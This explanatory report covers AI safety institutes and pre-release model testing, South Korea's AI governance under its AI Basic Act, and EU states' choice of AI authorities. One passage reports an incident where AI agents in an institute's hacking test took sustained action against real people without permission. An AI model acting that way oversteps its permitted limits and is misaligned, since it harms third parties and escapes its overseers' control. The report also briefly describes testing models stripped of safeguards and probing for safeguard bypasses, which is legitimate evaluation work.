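| United States | November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Tests of American and foreign models, voluntary standards |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Guides to evaluation and to simulated attacks on models |
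| Singapore | May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Testing methods, especially across languages |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | Research funding and government research projects |

Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. The institute uses the initials CAISI, as the American centre did until 2026. None of these five bodies can order a company to hand over a model. South Korean law sets out the tasks of that country's institute, but they are also mainly research and support.

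### How an institute tests a model

Pre-release testing usually starts with a written agreement between the institute and the developer. In May 2026 the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and confirmed that it had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the web page about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer.

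The developer then provides access, and may supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to answer without refusing. The version ordinary customers use refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it shows how well the model refuses but little about what it could do if someone got around its safeguards. AISI received helpful-only versions when it tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

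The institute next chooses the test tasks. To measure hacking ability, for example, testers can give a model practice systems to attack and count how many it breaks into. To study biological risk, they may compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Evaluators call the difference "uplift", and NIST has asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring it. AISI built Inspect, a free software tool for running such tests, and several other institutes also use it, including the American one.

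These tests can themselves cause harm. During a routine test of hacking abilities, AI agents run by AISI took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, an incident that AISI itself disclosed. An institute that tests dangerous abilities also needs an inspector, and a ministry that both runs the institute and relies on its reputation is not ideal for that role.

After testing a model, the institute reports its findings to the developer and may test the model again once the developer has changed it. It can also inform its government. The developer decides whether to fix a weakness, delay the release or accept the risk. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, this work is meant to help governments understand the risks and companies make their systems more secure.

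The public sees less of what the institutes find. Developers describe some findings in "system cards", reports that they write themselves and publish with new models. The institutes sometimes publish their own results, as the British and American ones did after jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. More often AISI combines results from many models, as in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. Combining results protects trade secrets but makes it harder for a regulator or customer to judge a particular product.

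### Seventeen days without access

The British institute's voluntary access to AI models can be fragile. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which cites the Politico story. A senior American official defended it by saying that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

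On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its position, and The Straits Times repeated the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again show their models to Britain's AISI early without upsetting the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. They generally admire AISI but conclude that it can no longer take its special access for granted.

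AISI has no enforcement powers, so the companies had no reason to fear a British fine, but a request from their own government was still enough to interrupt AISI's access to their models. Britain would have to pass a law to give AISI a right to see models. Even then, Britain might struggle to enforce that right against an American developer that had not yet offered its model there.

Institutes don't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't reliably recall them, however bad the findings are. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The most capable models are closed, so institutes rely on voluntary access to test the models for which an early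 warning would be most useful.

### The EU puts testing and enforcement in one office

The EU relies on its AI Office, rather than a separate institute, both to evaluate general-purpose models and to enforce the rules on them. The office has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

If a developer sends the AI Office incomplete documents about a powerful model, the Office can demand more information. If that is still not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 92, the Commission can require access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and name the possible fine. The Commission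 can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market.

In the British system, a developer that disliked AISI's questions could stop answering them. The EU's power is limited, though. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to test every model before release, and developers of models with systemic risk do most of the testing themselves. AISI tries to find weaknesses before customers get the model, while the AI Office may get involved only after it has reason to suspect a problem.

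### The international network

Governments also did not want each institute to invent its own tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped "safety" and "institutes", and it fits the narrower aim of finding reliable ways to measure what models do. Governments can agree on that aim even if they have different views of regulation. The network has since published key practices and open questions for evaluators, according to NIST, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work,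 according to AISI.

The network's members have run three joint testing exercises. This section also covers a later British-American test outside that series because it assessed a new model.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic questions, answers based on a supplied text, and questions in several languages | Small differences in method can affect scores |
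| Languages, published June 2025 | Singapore (lead), Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm |
| AI agents, July 2025 | The same nine members | A mix of open and closed models | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Lessons about method, with no ranking of models |
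| Kimi K3, July 2026 | United Kingdom, United States | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Hacking abilities | The model trailed the leading American ones |

The pilot was the closest thing to a test of whether different institutes reach the same findings. The three teams tested the same model on the same topics and found that seemingly minor choices, such as how they set up the model and worded the questions, affected the results. If one institute reports a score of 60 per cent and another reports 70, a regulator cannot assume that either made a mistake or that the model changed between tests.

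In the language exercise, the participants also used a second AI model to grade many answers and compared its judgements with those of people. The two sometimes disagreed, and the automatic grader's reliability varied. A low score in Kiswahili could therefore reflect weak safeguards, a poor translation or a poor grader. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders. The exercise was useful, but it did not show that nine institutes would independently reach the same verdict on one model.

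Participants in the agent exercise said they cared more about how to test than about the results. An agent takes many steps, so its score depends on the number of attempts and the tools that testers allow. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

The Kimi K3 test had a more practical purpose, which was to help governments and businesses prepare before anyone could download the model. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates. Their joint finding is not evidence that they would have agreed if they had worked separately.

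System cards are weak evidence that AISI and the American centre find different things. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. But the larger British team may simply have had more time, and the companies chose what to include.

### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

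The main argument for separating safety institutes from regulators is that a company has good reason to hide weaknesses from a body that can fine it. Events in 2025 give this argument some support. The American centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Both institutes also tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Anthropic changed the filters' design in response, according to a summary by Burges Salmon. OpenAI said its voluntary work with both institutes had led to "real-world security improvements".

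These accounts come from the companies, which are unlikely to publicize advice they ignored. The cases also concern faults that a developer would want to fix anyway, since a hijacked product drives away customers. They are fair evidence that cooperation finds bugs, but only weak evidence that it restrains companies, because neither case shows a company giving up a profitable release because an institute objected.

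The American response to Mythos and Fable in 2026 shows that a government can act forcefully on AI without any duty to consider its safety institute's evidence. The US centre appears to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the government used export controls to block the two models, and its director was reportedly briefed on their technical capabilities. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's tests seem to have had little influence. The centre also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, no federal official or AI company is legally obliged to listen to it.

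The British institute has no more power to give orders than the American centre, yet Transformer judged it more influential across government. The American centre's weakness therefore cannot come only from its lack of legal powers. Money, staff and access to ministers probably explain some of the difference.

Some regulators successfully combine testing with setting standards. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the same federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the agency can buy cars from a dealer, while an AI tester needs the developer's trust or a legal right of access to test an unreleased model.

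Combining the jobs also carries a risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role because the agency's director both sets the threshold for covered models and judges which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that independent federally funded research centres assess the models and that government agencies keep the final decision. The same concern applies to the AI Office, although the Commission could partly address it by using its power to appoint outside experts.

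An institute's findings can also have effects without a regulator. The American centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before purchase. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar arrangement for Britain, in which AISI would help set requirements for private firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them. A developer that wanted such contracts would have to take the tests seriously, but one that sold only to consumers could still ignore them.

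A law could also leave testing with the institute and require a regulator to respond publicly to its findings within a fixed time, much as the EPA must respond to other departments' comments on pesticide rules. The institute would not be involved in fines, and officials could no longer quietly ignore its findings. Companies might share less if they knew that every serious finding would reach a regulator, but nobody has tested how much less. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would mainly write the American centre's existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would not settle how the centre should relate to regulators.

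## How South Korea put AI policy under a presidential committee, 2024 to January 2026

South Korea's president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which decides AI policy. The committee approves a national plan every three years and can recommend changes to any ministry's AI rules. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) writes most of the detailed rules and enforces them. The AI Safety Institute studies AI risks, and the law also provides for an AI Policy Center to support policy makers.

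South Korea's presidential committee on AI began under a presidential decree in 2024, came under a second decree in September 2025, and has operated under the AI Basic Act since 22 January 2026.

### Yoon's committee and MSIT's law

President Yoon Suk Yeol launched the National AI Committee, as it was then called, in Seoul on 26 September 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, the committee decided that day to build a national AI computing centre for 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion), open a safety institute in November and seek a general AI law by the end of the year. The aim was to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. The culture minister and the head of the data protection authority attended as government members and promised a cooperative approach to the use of copyrighted works and personal data in AI training.

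MSIT had wanted such a law for years. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces the idea to a government strategy of December 2019. MSIT asked one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency, to write a draft, and members of the 2020–2024 parliament introduced eleven bills. A merged bill passed a subcommittee in February 2023 but went no further. MSIT had wanted it to include the principle that companies could release AI first and face regulation later. Civil society groups attacked this principle, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it.

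The next parliament dropped the principle and merged nineteen new bills into one. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the bill's passage, counts five from Yoon's party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides. This broad support helps explain why parliament still passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching Yoon for declaring martial law.

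Lawmakers knew the text was unfinished. The chair of the committee that reviews bills before the final vote said it was right to go ahead "with the passenger doors open" and fix any problems by amendment.

Park also explains why MSIT ended up in charge. The government formed it by merging a science ministry with a communications ministry, and gave AI to the part that regulates telecoms companies. In his view, MSIT chose one general law over separate rules for each sector partly to gain authority over a new technology that other ministries also wanted to control. His description of the statute is easy to check, but his account of MSIT's motives relies partly on his own experience as a participant in this dispute. In 2021 he advised MSIT against copying the EU, and he now works in one of the committee's divisions.

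The committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a paper from its third meeting on 20 February 2025, is a plan for more computing power, better Korean models and more AI specialists. MSIT's minister submitted it, and the proposed decision was a single sentence adopting the attached plan. MSIT thus supplied the content, and the committee gave it the backing of the whole government. Yoon was still suspended from office, so the committee worked under an acting president.

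### A new president enlarges the committee

Lee Jae Myung won the June 2025 presidential election after promising to strengthen the committee and lead AI policy himself. On 4 September, his government replaced the old decree with a new one, which Digital Policy Alert lists as *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. A comparison in Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) shows the main changes.

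| | National AI Committee | National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three, including a full-time one from outside government |
| Ministers added | | Defence, health and welfare, environment, labour, and small businesses |
| Tasks | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, finding and improving regulations | The same tasks, plus long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on their results |
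| AI officers | No council | A council that includes vice-ministers and deputy mayors |

The old committee had formally adopted MSIT's plan in February, so Shin & Kim's description of it as mainly advisory is a little too simple. The bigger change is that, after a decision, the new committee can check whether ministries have carried out their AI projects and settle how they divide the work.

The committee first met in its new form on 8 September 2025. According to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report by the American think tank ITIF, the agenda had four items. The committee led work on a national action plan and its own operating rules, MSIT led the plans for the computing centre, and ministries prepared the detailed rules for the AI Basic Act.

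On 30 December 2025, parliament amended the Act to include the committee's new name and wider role. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide, says the amendment, Act No. 21311, also expanded the membership. The official English text now calls the committee the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The amended provisions on the committee took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as the Act itself, so the original provisions never applied. The September decree governed the committee until then.

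Sources disagree about the contents of the accompanying enforcement decree. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says the decree does little more than set dates and repeal the September decree. The Asia Business Daily's *Implementation of the AI Basic Act*, reporting an MSIT announcement, says it sets out the committee's membership and operation, its sub-committees, special committees and support team, and the council of AI officers. MSIT's account is more plausible, because repealing the September decree without replacing it would have left the committee without most of its working rules.

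### The master plan, the committee and its recommendations

Article 6 requires MSIT's minister to draw up an AI master plan with other ministries every three years. The plan covers skills, ethics, investment and the government's response to social change, and the committee must approve it. The December 2025 amendment added standards for releasing public data that companies can use to train AI. It also requires policymakers to consider the views of people who have difficulty using AI, such as older and disabled people, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site.

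In practice, the committee did much of the work on the first plan. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), or Korea AI Action Plan, records about 100 meetings in three months and an overnight debate before the draft was ready in November 2025. The committee adopted the final version in February 2026, and the cover lists both the committee and MSIT as issuers. Most of this work came before Article 6 took effect, so the next plan will better show whether MSIT does the drafting.

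Article 7 places the committee under the president, who chairs it. The other members are ministers, presidential staff and experts from outside government. This gives the committee more authority than an ordinary meeting of ministries, because its chair can overrule or replace a minister who objects. But if a president lost interest in AI, the committee could lose much of its influence while keeping the same legal powers.

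Under Article 8, the committee decides on the master plan, research and investment strategy, and regulations that need improvement. *Korea's New AI Law*, published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, notes that the committee also promotes AI in manufacturing, services and the public sector. The EU separates these tasks more clearly. The AI Act regulates the market, and programmes such as Horizon Europe fund research.

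The committee can also issue recommendations and opinions to government bodies. If it recommends changing a law or an administrative system, the body responsible must draw up a plan for the change. But Article 8 does not let the committee write the new rule itself, and it sets no deadline for the plan or penalty for failing to produce one.

Under Article 9, members with a conflict of interest may have to step aside from a decision. This matters because the committee includes outside experts whose employers or research could benefit from government money.

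### Sub-committees and AI officers

Fifty people can't examine every policy together, so Article 10 lets the committee create sub-committees, special committees and expert advisory groups. In September 2025 it had eight sub-committees:

- technology innovation and infrastructure
- data
- global cooperation
- society
- science and talent
- defence and security
- industrial applications and ecosystems
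- public-sector applications

The first committee had a sub-committee for safety and trust, which officials expected to deal with deepfakes and fake news. The 2025 list of sub-committees has none with that name. The society group may have taken over some of its work, but the change is consistent with the committee giving more attention to building and using AI. According to ITIF, the sub-committees also help review the government's AI budget, which rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) in 2026. This could give them considerable influence, since ministries would need their support for new projects.

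The council of AI officers links the committee to the staff who carry out its decisions. Each participating ministry names a vice-minister as its AI officer, and local governments can name a deputy mayor or an official of similar rank. The president chooses the council's chair from the committee's members. When the council discussed the draft action plan in 2025, its chair was the president's senior secretary for AI.

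This is close to the central command that Freeman and Rossi describe. A minister who disagrees with a decision can argue against it in the committee, but the minister's deputy then has to report to a council led by the president's staff. The arrangement should make delays by a ministry easier to notice. It may also discourage officials from reporting bad news.

### A policy centre that exists mainly on paper

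Article 11 provides for an AI Policy Center to help prepare the master plan, study how AI affects society and the economy, and predict which new laws the country will need. MSIT can designate an existing organisation to do this work.

The Policy Center had apparently not been set up by the summer of 2026. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a July paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, found that its establishment "remains unaddressed" and named no organisation that runs it.

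The National Information Society Agency would be an obvious candidate for the designation. It wrote MSIT's first draft of the Act and published the guidelines on how companies should follow it, so it may already be doing some of the centre's work without the title. The missing designation still matters because MSIT both prepares the master plan and enforces the Act. A centre with a public mandate to analyse AI's effects could show where the plan was failing, although it would be less independent if MSIT chose its operator and set its tasks.

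### The AI Safety Institute

MSIT opened the AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, a month before parliament passed the Act. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded research organisation, hosts it, and the plan at launch was to hire about 30 people. Article 12 of the Act gave the institute a legal basis but did not set its staffing or budget.

The institute analyses AI risks, develops ways to test for them and works with its counterparts abroad. MSIT, not the institute, enforces the Act's safety duties for the most powerful systems. These duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

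ITIF argues that computing power is a poor guide to danger. It proposes a larger role for the institute, which would instead test systems already in use in important sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would produce better evidence about products such as medical software, but it would not replace checks before release, since some of the harm might already have happened by the time the institute found a fault.

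The amended Act also allows for other AI research institutes, separate from the Safety Institute. These institutes are meant to help South Korea build AI, and they do not take over the Safety Institute's task of studying AI's dangers. The Ministry of Science and ICT's list of articles (2026) places the Safety Institute in the chapter on governance. Article 22-2, on AI research institutes, and Article 22-3, on research institutions for securing AI technology, are in the chapter on developing technology and industry. Neither article was in the original Act.

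### How the system treats an AI medical device

Suppose a company in Seoul has developed software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest scans and wants to sell it to hospitals in March 2026.

The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety decides whether the company can sell the software. It reviews medical devices, including software, for safety and performance, and it keeps this role under the AI Basic Act. The Ministry of Health and Welfare oversees hospitals and health policy, and its minister has had a seat on the AI committee since September 2025.

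The company must then consider the AI Basic Act. The Act's strictest duties for particular uses apply to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and is used in one of several listed areas. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the development and use of medical devices among these areas, so software that could miss a cancer almost certainly qualifies.

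Under Article 33, the company must check this itself before offering the product. If it is unsure, it can ask MSIT, which must answer and may set up a specialised committee to advise it. Article 33 itself does not require MSIT to consult the food and drug ministry, even though that ministry knows far more about scans and cancer.

The company must also manage the software's risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, have people supervise it, and keep records. It must tell users that the product relies on high-impact AI. Under Article 34, equivalent measures that the company has already taken under another law can count, subject to conditions in the enforcement decree. Some of its work for the food and drug ministry may therefore satisfy both laws, but the company must determine which parts do.

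Under MSIT's rules, according to Park, a business that deploys someone else's AI is a "user" whom the Act protects. The software company therefore has to protect the hospital, even if the hospital is larger and controls how its doctors use the software. The patient is only an "affected person", and Park finds that just one part of the Act, the impact assessment, protects affected persons. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a hospital that uses high-risk AI has duties of its own.

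Suppose doctors discover in the summer that the software misses more tumours in women than in men. The food and drug ministry can order the company to recall the software or stop selling it. MSIT can investigate whether the company managed the risks properly, and can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service. If the company ignores the order, MSIT can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. But MSIT has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so in 2026 losing the right to sell the software is a much bigger threat to the company than a fine.

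The Safety Institute has no power to approve or recall the software. It could develop a test for differences between groups of patients, which either ministry might use. The data protection authority would be involved if the company had trained the software on patient records without a legal basis.

The committee would not normally deal with a single product, but it might act if many device makers complained that MSIT and the food and drug ministry were demanding the same documents in different formats. It could then recommend a common procedure, and both ministries would have to plan how to introduce it.

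### Is the committee a "master regulator"?

ITIF welcomes the committee's power over national strategy and spending, but objects to its power over regulation. It argues that Article 8 turns the committee into a "de facto master regulator" that tells ministries how to change their rules without having their specialist knowledge, such as the health ministry's knowledge of medical AI or the financial regulator's knowledge of automated trading. It says rules from one central body would be too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones. ITIF wants parliament to remove the committee's power to dictate regulatory changes and leave the ministries to design and enforce the rules.

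The law's wording supports only part of this objection. Article 8 refers to recommendations and opinions, and the ministry writes the plan that follows. In the medical case, the food and drug ministry would therefore decide how a common procedure should work. The committee cannot approve a device, inspect a company or impose a fine.

Article 8 gives ministries no explicit way to refuse the committee's recommendations. A ministry has to draw up a plan for improvement even if it thinks a recommendation is a mistake, whereas the American EPA can disagree with other departments' comments on its pesticide rules. The committee also formally decides which regulations need to change, and its chair appoints the ministers who have to respond.

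Most of that pressure comes from the presidency and would remain if parliament adopted ITIF's amendment. A president who wanted looser rules for medical software could still tell the responsible minister to write them. Letting a ministry reject a recommendation if it published its reasons might be more useful. The committee could still push for action, and the public would learn when specialists disagreed with the committee.

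ITIF's description fits MSIT better than the committee. MSIT decides whether a product counts as high-impact, publishes guidelines, investigates companies and can order them to change or suspend a service. These powers cover hospitals, banks and schools, although MSIT's experience is mainly in science and telecoms. Park blames this background for the Act's focus on "users". A telecoms regulator is used to protecting customers from a powerful network operator, but an AI developer often lacks such power over a hospital or bank that uses its software.

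The committee made its first major attempt to change regulation in December 2025, when it published a draft action plan whose item 34 told MSIT to amend the AI Basic Act and its detailed rules. Park says the purpose was to correct structural flaws, including confusion about which companies have duties and whom they should protect. He has a stake in this too, since a proposal from a group he chaired served as a model for the item. The committee was telling the main AI regulator to repair a law that the regulator had helped to write, rather than imposing its own rules on expert ministries. MSIT can change its own guidelines, but changes to the Act need a vote in parliament.

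Japan also put its head of government in charge of AI policy, but it regulates AI less than South Korea does. Its 2025 AI law (Japanese Law Translation, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, 2025, available in English) created an AI Strategic Headquarters in the cabinet. The prime minister leads it and all the other members are ministers, whereas South Korea's committee also includes outside experts. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopts, and can ask other public bodies to cooperate. The law relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation, and has no fines for companies that develop or use AI. ITIF's objection would therefore be weaker in Japan, because the headquarters can influence ministries but has no general AI regulator to direct.

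### Final rules one day before the deadline

South Korea had almost 13 months between the Act's passage and its start date. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American research group, wrote in an early summary, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, that it expected MSIT to use the time to help prepare decrees and guidelines. Lee's Stimson paper concludes that the preparations were insufficient.

MSIT had promised a draft enforcement decree by the end of June 2025 but did not publish one until September. The committee then set a new target of early October for completing the detailed rules (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development*). The government missed that target too. It opened a 40-day public consultation on 12 November, and the president signed the final decree on 21 January 2026. The Act took effect the next day, and the guidelines came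 out the same day.

The delay was a particular problem because the Act leaves so much to these documents. For example, it puts AI developers and the businesses that use their products in one broad group, so MSIT had to explain which duties applied to whom. Companies could prepare from the drafts, but those were still changing. In a December survey of 101 AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that supports new companies, 98 per cent said they were not ready. Start-ups that dislike a law have a reason to say this, but the late publication makes the answer believable.

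Lee also includes the committee in the slow preparations of 2025, but this criticism is less convincing. A version of the committee had met since September 2024, and the Safety Institute had also opened before the Act passed. The rules and the Policy Center were late. The change of president in June 2025 probably slowed the work too, because the new government reorganised the committee while MSIT was still writing the decree.

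Some lawmakers and businesses wanted more time, and one proposal would have delayed the Act until January 2029. The National Human Rights Commission warned against postponing its regulatory provisions. The government compromised by requiring companies to comply from January 2026 but not fining them for at least a year.

Lee thinks extending this grace period would be a mistake. The paper recommends phasing in enforcement, as the EU has done, and raising the maximum fine, which is too small to worry a large company. It also recommends that MSIT define high-impact AI together with the ministries that know each sector. This would address part of ITIF's complaint without changing the committee's powers. The maker of the cancer software, for example, could get one answer from MSIT and the food and drug ministry before applying for approval.

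## How unitary EU states chose their AI authorities, 2025 to 2026

Each EU government had until 2 August 2025 to decide which of its own bodies would check AI systems. Germany, Austria and Belgium are federal states, so they also had to work out what their regions would do. The other 24 member states are unitary, and their central governments could in principle decide alone, but most of them still missed the deadline.

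### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. According to the Future of Life Institute, which tracks the national choices, these bodies may need to check systems including some biometric systems, and products that already needed an outside check under other EU laws.

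Governments can appoint any kind of public entity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*, a guide to the duties of member states. Cyprus gave both jobs to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland divided them among existing regulators for energy, transport, medicines and other fields.

A country with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. Article 70 does not give the contact point any power over the other authorities.

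The Act requires the authorities to be independent and impartial, and to have enough money, equipment and staff. It lists the expertise those staff must have, including AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but sets no minimum number of staff. Governments must report on these resources to the Commission every two years. Before the first deadline, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, sent them guidance on what to submit. The Act does not require governments to publish these reports, so outsiders can often see which bodies a country has chosen but not how many people there work on AI.

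### The bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 of the AI Act lets equality bodies, ombudsmen, data protection authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights see the documents companies keep under the Act. If the documents don't show whether an AI system violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to test it. An equality body could therefore ask for a test of a hiring tool that seemed to mark down older people, but it could not use the Act to take the tool off the market.

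Governments had to list these bodies by 2 November 2024. All 27 have now done so. Hungary and Latvia each list one body, while Spain lists 20. This was probably easier than choosing authorities under Article 70 because these bodies already existed and had legal powers. A market surveillance authority for AI needs new powers to inspect and fine, which usually require a new law.

### How many states have complied

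In March 2026, eight of the 27 EU member states were on the European Commission's list of single points of contact, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service. The list still had eight countries in April: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission's web page with the list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marks Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as still awaiting a final national decision.

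The Future of Life Institute instead tracks whether a state has both kinds of authority. On 17 June 2026 it found that nine states had both, 12 had made partial progress and six had appointed neither. Only five of the nine are also on the Commission's list. The other four, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, have blank entries there.

The Commission's official list seems to be updated late. Slovenia's law entered into force in November 2025, but five months later the Commission still marked its choice as pending. The institute's count is therefore more reliable, and even by that count only a third of member states were ready ten months after the deadline.

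The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a late state, which starts with a formal letter and can end in the EU's Court of Justice. In April 2026 the Commission still said on its web page only that it "may" do this. Its record under other laws varies. The Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing, began to apply in September 2023. Agence Europe reported that by May 2024 the Commission had sent formal letters to 18 countries that had failed to appoint a coordinator.

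The Commission took much longer to act under the EU's deforestation law. Governments had to name authorities by 30 December 2023, but the Commission opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland only in November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The EU had postponed that law's main duties in the meantime, so the missing authorities mattered less. It has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and already need authorities to enforce them.

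### Who does what in six countries

Denmark's digital minister told the Danish parliament that other countries had chosen very different contact points. Some were existing authorities for cybersecurity, telecoms, consumer rights or data protection, and one was new. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a survey of the national choices, found that countries tend to give the notifying role to few bodies and market surveillance to many.

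| Country | Legal basis | Market surveillance | Notifying authority | Single point of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Agency created in 2023, wider AI law still a draft in June 2026 | AI agency (AESIA) and sector regulators | Directorate-General for AI (proposed) | AESIA |
| Ireland | Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 | 15 existing bodies | Two ministers and two regulators | Enterprise minister, later a national AI office |
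| Italy | Law 132 of 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency, with financial regulators in their own field | Agency for Digital Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency |
| France | Legislative proposal | Existing regulators | Existing authorities | Consumer protection directorate |
| Netherlands | Draft law of April 2026 | Ten sector authorities | The same ten | Inspectorate for digital infrastructure |
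| Denmark | Law 467 of 2025 | Three bodies, for prohibited practices only | Agency for Digital Government | Agency for Digital Government |

The number of authorities matters most when a company deals with several of them. Suppose a bank uses one supplier's software both to decide who gets a loan and to rank job applicants. The Act normally leaves AI directly connected with financial services to the financial supervisor, who would therefore check the loan software. Hiring is not a financial service, so a different authority would check the ranking software. The two authorities might disagree about what the supplier has to document, although both would apply the same articles of the Act.

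### Spain built a new agency

Spain created its Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA), an autonomous agency attached to the digital ministry, in 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act. Novelli and colleagues warned that a new agency takes a long time to set up, but Spain started early. All of AESIA's staff work on AI, so they don't compete for attention with colleagues who inspect toys or banks.

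AESIA shares AI regulation in Spain with other authorities. The government's draft law of March 2025 would leave credit scoring to the Bank of Spain and give the data protection agency a role in biometric systems. The law was still a draft in June 2026, and the proposed notifying authority was waiting for it to pass. The Future of Life Institute rated Spain's arrangements as only partly clear, even though Spain had the EU's first specialised AI agency.

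In the bank's case, AESIA would check the hiring software and the Bank of Spain would check the loan software. If they disagreed over their powers, they would have to reach an agreement themselves, or the supplier would have to challenge one of them in court. The Spanish prime minister can settle such disputes between ministries, but not one involving the Bank of Spain, which is independent of the government.

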